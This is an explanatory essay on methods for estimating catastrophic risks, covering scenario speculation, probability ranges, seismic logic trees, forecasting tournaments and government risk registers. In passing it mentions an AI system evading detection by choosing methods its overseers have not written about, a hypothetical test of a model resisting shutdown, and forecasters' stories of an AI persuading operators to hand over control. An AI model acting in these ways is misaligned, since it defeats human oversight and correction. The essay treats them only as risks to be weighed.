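Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose shrinking the catch-all by systematically imagining new catastrophes. They divide catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those known to God alone. Writing a plausible new scenario moves an event from the third class to the second, and the event moves to the first if it happens.

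The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario specifies a car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the south-west. Insurers can work out which buildings and workers they cover in the affected area.

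For AI, one organisation would write a detailed story, such as one in which a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters, people who estimate risks for insurers, would then estimate the story's probability and the loss it would cause. The organisation would combine these with estimates for events that have already happened, publish the result and write another story. A good story also includes a point where someone could have prevented the disaster, so it may suggest a precaution.

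Separating the writers who develop scenarios from the underwriters who assign probabilities to them is meant to keep a story from being judged likely just because it is frightening. This is sensible because writers have good reason to make their stories convincing, but a story's detail can also mislead people who didn't write it, as the story about Poland misled professional forecasters in 1982. Underwriters would do better if they also had to estimate the probability of the broader event, such as any chemical attack on a city, without seeing the story.

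Detail also makes it harder to assign a probability to a scenario. The chance of that exact bomb on that exact corner is close to zero, so an underwriter has to decide which similar attacks to include. If one scenario covers "a bomb in Atlanta" and another covers "a radioactive attack on an American city", adding their probabilities counts some attacks twice. The terrorism exercise mostly avoids this problem because insurers are asked to report losses, not probabilities.

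Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a formal model. Catastrophes of a given kind arrive at an average rate λ and cause an average loss ξ, so the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. An analyst who doesn't speculate notices only a share π of the imagined risk, and underestimates the yearly loss by:

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If underwriters expect a certain kind of attack once a century, with a loss of $50 billion each time, the expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst who accounts for only a fifth of that misses $400 million a year.

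The formula measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the truth. In the basic model, the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero, so we would expect speculation to improve the result. But if they overestimate the rate tenfold, an analyst who ignored most of the story may be closer to the truth. The paper considers such overanxious estimates separately and finds that speculation helps if underwriters become more sceptical as stories become more extreme.

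The model also assumes that one catastrophe doesn't change the chance of another. Real attacks tend to come in clusters, for instance after someone discovers a new weakness in widely used software, and damage to a power grid can spread to banks and transport. The model further assumes that each round of speculation is independent of the others and that nobody forgets a scenario once it is written down. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge most of these simplifications and argue that speculation would still help without them.

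They also suggest keeping some scenarios secret because of a danger peculiar to AI. A system trying to avoid detection might choose a method that its overseers had not written about. Criminals could also learn from published scenarios.

The model gives no estimate of how much risk remains in the class known to God alone. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have speculated at length may underestimate it, much as people who saw the incomplete car diagram underestimated "all other problems". An organisation that had written 200 scenarios could test its list by counting how many new incidents were already on it. If half were missing, the catch-all category would still be large, at least for incidents of that size.

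### Using a range instead of one number

Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi and James Joyce, think that people with poor evidence should have a range of credences instead of a single one. A person might give heads a 50% chance both for a coin that has landed heads in half of a million tosses and for a coin that may be heavily biased in an unknown direction, although she knows far more about the first. With a range, she could give 50% for the first coin and 10% to 90% for the second.

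A range, also called an imprecise credence, represents a set of probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. Each probability in the set and the probabilities of the alternatives must still add up to 100%, so an analyst who gives a catastrophe between 1% and 20% must give its absence between 80% and 99%. Ranges also lessen the partition problem, because the analyst can include the answers from several ways of dividing the scenarios instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

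But a range still requires judgement. She has to explain why it stops at 20% and not at 30%, and she may have no better reason for the endpoints than for a single number. If she avoids the choice by starting with everything from 0% to 100%, no evidence can narrow her range, because a credence of exactly 0% or 100% never changes. Even a moderate range can widen before it narrows. Suppose the two people in an earlier example, who began at 1% and 30%, were instead one person with that range. The first piece of evidence would widen it from 29 percentage points to about 44, and only further evidence would narrow it.

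Acting on a range of probabilities is the greater problem. A precaution that costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $10 billion is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 10%. An analyst whose range is 1% to 20% can't tell whether to take it. She needs an extra rule, such as preparing for the highest probability in the range, and different rules lead to different decisions.

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Adam Elga (2010) argues that no rule for making decisions with a range of credences is satisfactory. Suppose a person is offered two bets on a claim, one right after the other, and knows in advance that she will be offered both. In the first, she loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. In the second, she wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. A person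 with a single credence would always take at least one, because the first is worth taking at any credence below 60% and the second at any credence above 40%. But if her credences range from 10% to 80%, the first bet has an expected loss at 80% and the second at 10%, so a cautious rule tells her to refuse each in turn.

Defenders of probability ranges reply that the bettor in Elga's example should plan for both bets together, since she knows about them in advance. That works there, but governments rarely know which choices they will face next. A health department that rejects one precaution this year and another next year may find that it would have been better off adopting both.

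An analyst can use a single probability for decisions and still acknowledge that her evidence is weak by saying how much a particular finding would change that probability. Two people might both give an AI catastrophe a 10% chance. If a well-run test showed a model resisting shutdown, one might move to 12% and the other to 40%. A funder deciding whether to pay for that test would want to know about this difference, but couldn't learn it if each person only gave a range of 5% to 20%.

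## Combining models and experts that disagree

A funder who consults ten specialists about a catastrophe may get ten different probabilities. Engineers who design nuclear power plants have the same problem with earthquakes. They need to know how strongly the ground might shake, but seismologists disagree about how faults break and how the shaking spreads. Waiting for earthquakes won't settle the disagreement, because the shaking that worries designers may come only once in 10,000 years. Since the 1980s, seismologists have combined rival models in a single calculation called a logic tree.

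### How a logic tree works

A logic tree is a diagram of alternative models with a weight on each branch. The weights at each fork add up to 100%. The analyst calculates the hazard separately for each branch, then reports the weighted mean and the spread of the results.

Suppose seismologists disagree about whether a fault near a planned reactor always breaks in short sections or can break along its whole length, as the trench off Tohoku did.

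| Model | Weight | Yearly chance of dangerous shaking | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault breaks only in sections | 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.008% |
| Whole fault can break at once | 20% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020% |
| Weighted mean | | About 1 in 3,600 | 0.028% |

The whole-fault model has 20% of the weight but contributes 71% of the mean. If the analyst cut its weight to 10%, the mean would fall to about 1 in 5,300.

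Logic trees used in practice branch many times. *Deaggregation of Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard* (Powers, Shome and Petersen, 2017) describes the one that the USGS uses for California, which has 21,600 branches. It combines 1,440 sets of assumptions about where and how often earthquakes happen with five models of ground shaking, each in three versions.

The scientists who built the California tree gave sensible reasons for their weights, but none that explains why a weight should be 30% and not 25%. They gave two maps of the faults 50% each because they had no reason to prefer either. They cut the weight of one model of how fast the faults slip from 20% to 10% because it produced some alarmingly high speeds. For the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude 5, they gave 10% to a rate of 6.5, 60% to 7.9 and 30% to 9.6. They gave the high rate more weight than the low one because geological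 evidence suggests that large earthquakes were more common over the long run than in the record since 1850.

The USGS usually publishes only the mean of its hazard estimates, which Powers and colleagues found leaves out a wide spread among the branches of its model. In downtown Los Angeles, the estimated hazard changed little between the 2008 and 2014 editions, and the spread across the 2014 branches was far larger than that change. They also found that the choice of shaking model had a strong effect, while the maximum size of earthquakes away from known faults had hardly any. An agency could rank its uncertainties this way to decide what to study next.

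A logic tree can combine only the models it is given. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Epistemic and Non-epistemic Values in Earthquake Engineering*, compare two nuclear plants hit by the 2011 tsunami. Analysts for Fukushima planned for an earthquake no larger than the magnitude 7.8 one in 1938 and expected a tsunami of at most 6.1 metres, but the wave was about 13 metres high. Analysts for the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, also considered an earthquake in 869 and allowed for a tsunami of 13.6 metres, and the tsunami did not disable their plant. Better weights could not have raised the Fukushima estimate above 6.1 metres, because a weighted mean cannot exceed the highest estimate on the tree.

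### Who sets the weights

In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Their median estimates were fairly close for most sites, but their means differed a lot. The difference caused consternation because nobody could fully explain it.

This is partly because Livermore's estimates were more spread out. Suppose two teams each have three equally weighted branches. One team's branches give yearly chances of 1 in 20,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000, and the other's give 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Both medians are 1 in 10,000, but the means are about 1 in 8,600 and 1 in 2,700. The team that expresses more uncertainty therefore reports a higher mean hazard, and the plant's owner may have to pay for a stronger building.

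The government and the electricity industry asked a committee of seven, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), to find a better method. Its 1997 report, by Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, concluded that studies disagreed mainly because of how they had gathered and combined expert opinion, and less because of the science. The committee defined four levels of study. At the lower three, an analyst called a technical integrator reviews the evidence and sets the weights. The highest level is for the most complex questions and uses a panel:

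1. Proponents argue for their own models, and the panel questions them.
2. Each panel member evaluates the whole range of defensible views, including those she rejects.
3. Each member then advises a facilitator on how to represent the views of the technical community as a whole.
4. The facilitator combines this advice, with equal weights if they represent the community fairly and unequal weights if they don't.
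5. Independent reviewers follow the work while it is going on, when they can still correct it.

Budnitz and colleagues did not expect the experts to agree, and they did not want the facilitator to act as a super-expert who decides who is right. The study's sponsors warned that strictly equal weights can let one extreme opinion determine the final hazard estimate. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) later revised the procedure, which dozens of projects have used.

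The SSHAC procedure makes it harder for a loud or stubborn expert to dominate and lets outsiders see where each weight came from. But it is designed to represent what the community believes, and the community can be wrong. Before the 2004 Sumatra earthquake, a faithful summary of expert opinion about Tohoku would probably have given little weight to a magnitude 9 earthquake.

### What the weights mean

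Seismologists have used logic trees for four decades without agreeing on what a model's weight means. Zanetti and colleagues point out that every model simplifies, so strictly speaking none is true. This is a problem for the obvious reading, in which a weight of 30% means a 30% probability that the model is true. The weight could instead be the probability that the model is the best available, or the probability that it is the one people should use. On the last reading, the weights need not add up to 100%, since an analyst may think people should use none of the models on the tree.

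The dispute affects which number an engineer takes from the tree. Some seismologists hold that the weighted mean is the hazard. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva disagree in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, and illustrate their objection with coins. Tim has two biased coins, which land heads 40% and 30% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If somebody picks Tim or Tom at random before every toss, and then one of his coins at random, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But if the same unknown boy tosses the same unknown coin every time, the long-run frequency will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%.

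Marzocchi and colleagues argue that a fault is like the second game, because the correct model does not change from year to year. They would treat the branches as a sample of reasonable opinion and report the whole spread. For a single toss, 54% is still the right probability to bet with, which supports using the mean. But the spread matters over many tosses. Someone who knew only the 54% would give ten heads in a row a 0.2% chance. Averaging over all five coins gives 2.7%, because Tom's coins make long runs of heads fairly likely. Similarly, a government that relies on one disputed model to build ten reactors should worry more about several failures than the mean alone would suggest.

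An engineer who wants a single number can choose the mean or a percentile. In the tree for the planned reactor, the median is 1 in 10,000, the mean is about 1 in 3,600 and the 90th percentile is 1 in 1,000. Zanetti and colleagues argue that this choice depends on practical aims as well as science. An American regulator chose means partly because they are easy to calculate and to use in cost-benefit analysis. The owner of an empty warehouse might reasonably ignore the most alarming models, while the designer of a power plant might plan for them.

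### Thirty studies compared

If the spread of a logic tree measures ignorance, it should be wider where people know less. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, checked this in thirty single-site studies, all of nuclear sites except one of an oil platform. Analysts in fourteen of the studies reported following the SSHAC guidelines.

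They measured how much the branches of each tree disagreed about the strength of shaking to expect at a given frequency. In most studies, the 84th percentile estimate was between about 1.8 and 3.3 times the 16th. They expected some of the pattern. Trees for geologically stable regions, which have fewer earthquakes to learn from, generally showed more disagreement than trees for active ones. When several studies covered the same site, the later ones usually showed less.

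The researchers expected more disagreement about rarer shaking, but the spread was about the same for shaking that comes once in 475 years as for shaking that comes once in 100,000. Studies that followed the SSHAC guidelines did not have consistently wider or narrower spreads than the rest, although the rest varied more among themselves. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the United States planned to bury nuclear waste, a preliminary study had an unusually narrow spread. A later study at the highest SSHAC level had a spread more than twice as wide on one measure, probably because its team looked harder for sources of doubt.

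Aldama-Bustos and Douglas suggest using these figures as a benchmark, so that an analyst with an unusually narrow tree would have to explain why. They also warn against anchoring, or giving too much weight to earlier results. This matters because nobody has 100,000 years of records to check the trees against, so their similar spreads could come from shared knowledge or from a shared habit about how much doubt looks respectable.

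### When the argument itself may be wrong

Someone who reads that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance should also ask how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including that possibility. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument in the report is sound. The catastrophe can happen in a world where the argument is sound or in one where it isn't. The probability of the first is P(X|A), the chance of X if A is true, multiplied by P(A). Adding the equivalent for an unsound argument gives:

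P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

This is a logic tree with two branches, one of which is the catch-all for a flawed argument. A report that calculates a risk gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. In the paper's example, that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The sound branch contributes just under one in a billion and the flawed branch contributes one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

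One in a thousand is a reasonable or even optimistic estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill a patient, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong.

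They distinguish three places where an argument can fail:

- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- **Model.** The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
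- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.

If the theory, the model and the calculation each have a 99% chance of being good enough, assuming the ones before it are, there is about a 97% chance that the whole argument is good enough.

Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed matters only when the reported probability is extreme. If an argument puts a risk at 10%, a small chance of error might change the estimate to 10.001%. When the reported probability is tiny, almost any mistake in the argument leaves room for the true probability to be larger. The same reasoning lowers estimates that are close to certainty. Suppose an argument gives human extinction a 99% chance, but a reader thinks the argument is as likely to be flawed as sound, and would give extinction a 5%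 chance without it. Her estimate should be 52%, the average of the two.

### The collider safety reports

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders. The calculation that put RHIC's ten-year risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in 100 million takes about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. If the collider also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being deadly given such an error, the total risk would be about 3 in a million, or 150 times the published limit.

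RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. It left out an observation selection effect, since people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and found a risk below one in a trillion a year. Experts had missed a flaw in an important safety report, which bears on P(not A). But correcting the flaw revealed no danger, which is a reminder that P(X|not A) can be very small.

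For the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, the main fear was that it might create tiny black holes. A 2008 safety analysis gave three arguments, each of which would still help if the earlier ones failed:

1. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they didn't, they would have to shed their electric charge quickly to be more dangerous than those that natural collisions would create. Present physics suggests that they couldn't.
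3. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or natural ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, and they failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The arguments rely on some of the same physics, so they are not fully independent, but together they are much stronger than any one of them.

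Ord and colleagues still thought that this should not settle the question. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good basis for claiming that, and admitted that people have "very little idea" what this chance should be.

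This is the weakest point of the method. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the general objection that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or how large the risk would be if it were, so anyone who includes these possibilities is guessing. In the one in a billion example, nearly all of the increase depends on P(X|not A), which nobody calculated. Changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total from about one in a million to about 2 in a billion.

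The guess has some basis. If an argument fails, a person should fall back on what she would have believed without it. She would have no reason to fear that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, and Ord and colleagues note that not dropping it seems just as likely to. A machine that creates conditions rarely seen near the Earth deserves more caution. The formula doesn't determine how much more, but it shows that refining the calculation inside a report soon stops being useful, and that a separate argument or an independent check would help more.

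### The persuasion tournament of 2022

There is no calculation of the risk of extinction from AI that could be corrected, so people ask experts how likely they think it is. The most elaborate attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. AI experts, superforecasters and other groups spent months exchanging forecasts and arguments, and they could earn money by persuading one another.

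| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. In earlier tests on shorter questions, such as the effects of COVID-19 policies, this had produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Reciprocal scoring works if thinking harder brings people closer to the truth, and if they have no easier way to guess what the others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first condition for AI extinction, because there is so little evidence to think about. The second condition may fail in future tournaments, because participants could start from the published medians of 3% or 0.38%. Their answers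 would then converge without anyone having learned anything, which is the anchoring that seismologists worry about.

The organisers reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In a follow-up study, they found that much of the disagreement came from basic differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. For example, one person may expect powerful technologies to spread slowly and give society time to adapt, while another expects sudden change. A single argument about AI is unlikely to change such a view, so more months of debate might not have helped.

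Written explanations from the tournament suggest why neither side gave way. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the forecasters had no quantitative models and mostly reasoned through stories, such as an AI that persuades the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because many people become AI researchers believing that AI can change the world, and people who already worry about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting. They say little about biases in the other direction because they think people who want to restrict AI have the burden of proof. That argument is about policy and gives no reason to think the true risk is low.

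The outcomes of some of the tournament's short-term questions are now known. In 2025 the institute reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more than the experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, years earlier than either group had expected. In 2026 the institute said recent test results suggested that the median expert on a newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress. These results favour the experts on the speed of AI, but they don't show who is right about extinction. In the 2025 review, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relation to how much long-term risk they saw.

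### Why scores cannot settle small probabilities

Even a very long record would not identify the better forecaster of rare catastrophes. Forecasts are usually scored with the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, or the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). The arithmetic behind an example from Narayanan and Kapoor shows why these scores would not help. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

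The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up 1% of all events. On those events the better forecaster gains at most about 0.01 on the logarithmic score, so her average advantage is roughly 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that, with a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts has a random error of about √(0.1/N). N has to be around a hundred million for this error to be well below 0.0001. Including the constant factors left out of this calculation would raise the number. Under the Brier score, it takes about a trillion forecasts.

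Scoring also treats overestimates and underestimates of a risk differently. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million loses almost nothing, but one who says 0% about an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. A forecaster who thinks a risk is equally likely to be negligible (one in 10,000) or 10% does best, on average, by reporting the mean of the two, about 5%.

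Defenders of these forecasts answer that the alternative is to use words such as "unlikely", which people understand in very different ways. Numbers don't fully solve that problem. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who called herself a techno-optimist while head of an American regulator because she gave AI doom only a 15% chance, a figure that many people would find terrifying.

A better defence is that changes in a forecast are useful even if its level is unreliable. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some news articles still said it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. An official who distrusted the 34% could still have taken the rise as a warning.

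Forecasts of the steps towards a catastrophe can also expose a testable disagreement. Suppose a sceptic gives an AI catastrophe a one in a million chance and a worried colleague gives it 10%. The sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down the American power grid for a day within five years, and her colleague thinks there is an 80% chance. If the attack happens, then under the rules of probability the sceptic's credence in catastrophe can rise at most a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, because she gave the attack a 1% chance. Her colleague's can rise at most to 12.5%. They would still be far apart, but both would have learned that the sceptic's view of AI was wrong about something important.

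This defence works best for events that happen within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record, but they object to using an untestable probability of extinction to justify burdensome restrictions. A good record on nearer events doesn't fully answer that objection, because someone can understand how fast AI is improving and still misjudge whether people will keep control of it.

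### The choice of average

When an official combines several forecasts into one, the method of averaging can matter more than who is on the panel. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and another gives it 0.01%. The ordinary mean is about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 0.3%. To calculate the latter, the official converts the probabilities to odds of about 0.111 and 0.0001, multiplies them, and takes the square root, which gives odds of about 0.0033.

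| Forecasts | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.33% |
| 3% and 0.38%, the tournament medians | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Nine experts at one in a million and one at 50% | 5.0% | 0.0004% |

The ordinary mean is right if one of the experts has the correct model and the official can't tell which. She can then treat the models as equally weighted branches of a logic tree, and the chance of catastrophe is the mean of the branches. The geometric mean makes more sense if all the experts are interpreting the same evidence and each is off by a random factor, since an estimate ten times too high then cancels one ten times too low.

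Each rule has a serious weakness. One alarmist can raise an ordinary mean to 5% even if nine colleagues see almost no danger, which is the problem the SSHAC sponsors had with equal weights. One person who answers 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the others answer. Neither person would change the median much, but it also would not change if the most worried expert on a panel of ten moved from 10% to 90%.

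Any average can also understate the combined evidence. Suppose two experts both started at 1%, and each then found independent evidence that raised her credence to 10%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 11. Someone who knew both pieces should multiply the original odds by 121, which gives 55%, yet every average of 10% and 10% is 10%. Experts on AI mostly read the same papers and have seen the same incidents, so their agreement doesn't justify a jump of that size. To find out how much of their evidence is independent, the official would have to ask them for their reasons as well as their numbers.

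## Ranking risks that are known unequally well

An official who has a single probability for each catastrophe can rank them by expected loss, but a ranked list doesn't show how much better the evidence is for asteroids than for AI. Three well-known assessments deal with this problem differently. One ranks AI first, another gives it no rank, and the third leaves it off the main list.

### Three published assessments

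The best-known ranking is in *The Precipice* (2020), where the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. RAND covers most of the same hazards but mainly describes how likely each hazard is to occur.

| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | RAND: likelihood of the event |
|---|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | "Deeply uncertain" |
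| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Little evidence |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | Rising, with no figure |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | One supereruption in about 15,000 years |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | One impact by a 3 km object in about 10 million years |

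Ord's figures are his personal judgments of probability, which he made after reading the research on each hazard. He warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. He also put the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30.

A reader can check Ord's figures for natural hazards against RAND's. RAND's rate of one supereruption in 15,000 years means a 0.67% chance in a century, which is 67 times Ord's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supereruption. If both are right, about one supereruption in 67 would cause such a catastrophe. For asteroids, the share is one in ten. A geologist could dispute either share by studying crops and climate.

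Ord's estimates for AI cannot be checked in a similar way, because no record exists to compare them with. He started from a roughly even chance that this century would produce AI able to outperform people at almost every task. Combined with his 1 in 10 estimate of disaster from AI, that implies a 1 in 5 chance of disaster if such AI arrives. He called AI the most speculative case for a major risk in his book. If the 1 in 10 estimate were three times too high, AI would still rank above nuclear war on his list, but a guess of this kind could be wrong by far more than that.

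RAND chose not to rank the hazards by probability because the evidence is sparse for many of them, and its analysts would have had low confidence in figures for the newest ones, even from a careful survey of experts. The hazards also arise from such different processes that comparing them by probability would hide more than it showed. RAND instead asked the same questions about each hazard, including how a catastrophe could unfold, what could prevent it and whether the risk is likely to change in the next decade. It judged harm by deaths, damage to ecosystems, social breakdown and loss of human capabilities.

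RAND then placed the hazards on a chart according to how far their effects would reach and how good the evidence is. AI that stops following human goals and deliberately caused pandemics both have global effects and poor evidence. Based on the hazards' positions, RAND advises governments to write and test response plans for well-understood dangers such as small asteroids, and to try out strategies against many different scenarios for AI. RAND stresses that low confidence in an estimate does not mean that the probability is low, so the chart helps a minister avoid mistaking poor evidence for safety. She cannot use it to decide whether to spend her next million on asteroids or AI.

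The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is for people who prepare for emergencies. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each, officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes, and place it on a grid with five bands for likelihood and five for impact. A pandemic and a failure of the water supply share the most alarming position, with catastrophic impact and a 5% to 25% chance in five years.

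AI is not among the 87 risks. The UK government treats it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually does damage. It uses a different method for these risks, and its *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 of them. Officials also consider how AI could worsen risks on the main register, for instance by making cyber attacks faster. The minister Dan Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next national register would include scenarios of losing control over AI. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that another department's AI risk register includes them, but he did not promise that the national register would.

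The choice of period also affects the ranking. If Ord's 1 in 10 chance over a century were spread evenly, it would be about 0.5% over five years, which falls in the second-lowest of the register's five likelihood bands. An emergency planner with a five-year horizon and a philosopher with a hundred-year horizon could agree about the risk from AI and still rank it very differently.

### Whose losses count

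Ranking by expected loss depends on what counts as a loss. Suppose a nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening and would kill 4 billion people, while another hazard has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion. The war has an expected loss of 40 million deaths and the other hazard 8 million, so the war ranks first. Now suppose that humanity would recover from the war, and that without extinction another 100 billion people would live in later centuries. If we count those future people as lost in an extinction, the other hazard has an expected loss of 108 million and ranks first.

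RAND describes the dispute over this second calculation. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, usually accept the calculation. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that it sets up a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Other critics think that a government has special duties to people alive now, especially those who are suffering. Defenders reply that these views are too parochial and give less guidance about which policy to choose.

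RAND looks for measures that both sides could support. That is sensible for a government that has to answer to both, but it doesn't settle how to rank the risks. An official who publishes a ranking by expected loss should at least include a version that counts only people alive today, so that readers can see how much the ranking depends on counting future people.

### What a grid hides

A grid is easier to fill in than a table of expected losses because officials need only choose a band. But the edges of the bands cause problems. Suppose two likelihood bands meet at 1% a year, and one impact band covers 1,000 to 10,000 deaths.

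| | Yearly probability | Deaths | Expected deaths a year | Position on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 1.1% | 1,100 | 12 | Higher likelihood, same impact |
| Risk B | 0.9% | 9,000 | 81 | Lower likelihood, same impact |

Risk A ranks above risk B even though A's expected loss is only about a seventh of B's. Narrower bands would make such mistakes smaller, but officials would then need the precise estimates that the grid was meant to let them do without.

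These mistakes are most common when severe events are also rare, as with asteroids. A hazard that kills a hundred times as many people but is a hundred times rarer has the same expected loss, so small differences decide the order, and bands remove those differences. Critics have warned that a grid can then do worse than ranking at random. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested this with data on infections from blood transfusions. They confirmed the problem but found it limited in practice, and advised letting grids inform decisions without determining them.

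Some organisations make the problem worse by multiplying the band numbers for likelihood and impact. The British likelihood bands mostly rise by factors of five (0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%). If the impact bands also rose by factors of five, a risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5 would have about the same expected loss as one with 3 and 3. Multiplying gives the first a score of 5 and the second a score of 9, so the rarer, more severe risk ranks lower. Adding the numbers correctly gives both a score of 6, because each step up either scale multiplies the expected loss by about five.

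The top impact band also understates global catastrophes, because it has no upper limit. Human extinction would score 5, the same as a long failure of the water supply. Using a reasonable worst case can also leave out most of the expected loss from a hazard with a heavy tail. Suppose Britain has a 10% chance in five years of a pandemic that kills 200,000 people, and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 30 million. Officials could reasonably exclude the second as highly unlikely, but its expected loss is 30,000 deaths, against 20,000 for the first.

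Leaving it out is defensible if the list is used to decide how many hospital beds or water tankers to have ready, because no stockpile would be enough for 30 million deaths, but it is a mistake to use the same list to decide which catastrophes deserve research or prevention.

Even a perfect ranking of hazards can be a poor guide to spending. In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, the risk analyst Cox (2009) points out that funding projects in ranked order until the money runs out may not produce the best set when their uncertain benefits are correlated. Suppose a funder can afford two of three projects, which on their own would save 10,000, 9,000 and 6,000 expected lives. If the first two would stop the same disaster in the same circumstances, funding both saves 10,000 expected lives, while funding the first and third saves 16,000.

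### Why unclear risks tend to rise

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, noticed that the hazards at the top of Ord's list are among the hardest to analyse. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, he argues that this would happen even if everyone reasoned perfectly.

Suppose an official hears of four possible threats to humanity and thinks each has a 10% chance of being a major risk. She can investigate only three of them. If the the risks are independent, there is a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that none of the three is major. If she finds that none is, her credence in each falls to nearly zero. The fourth stays at 10% because she has learned nothing about it, so it now ranks first.

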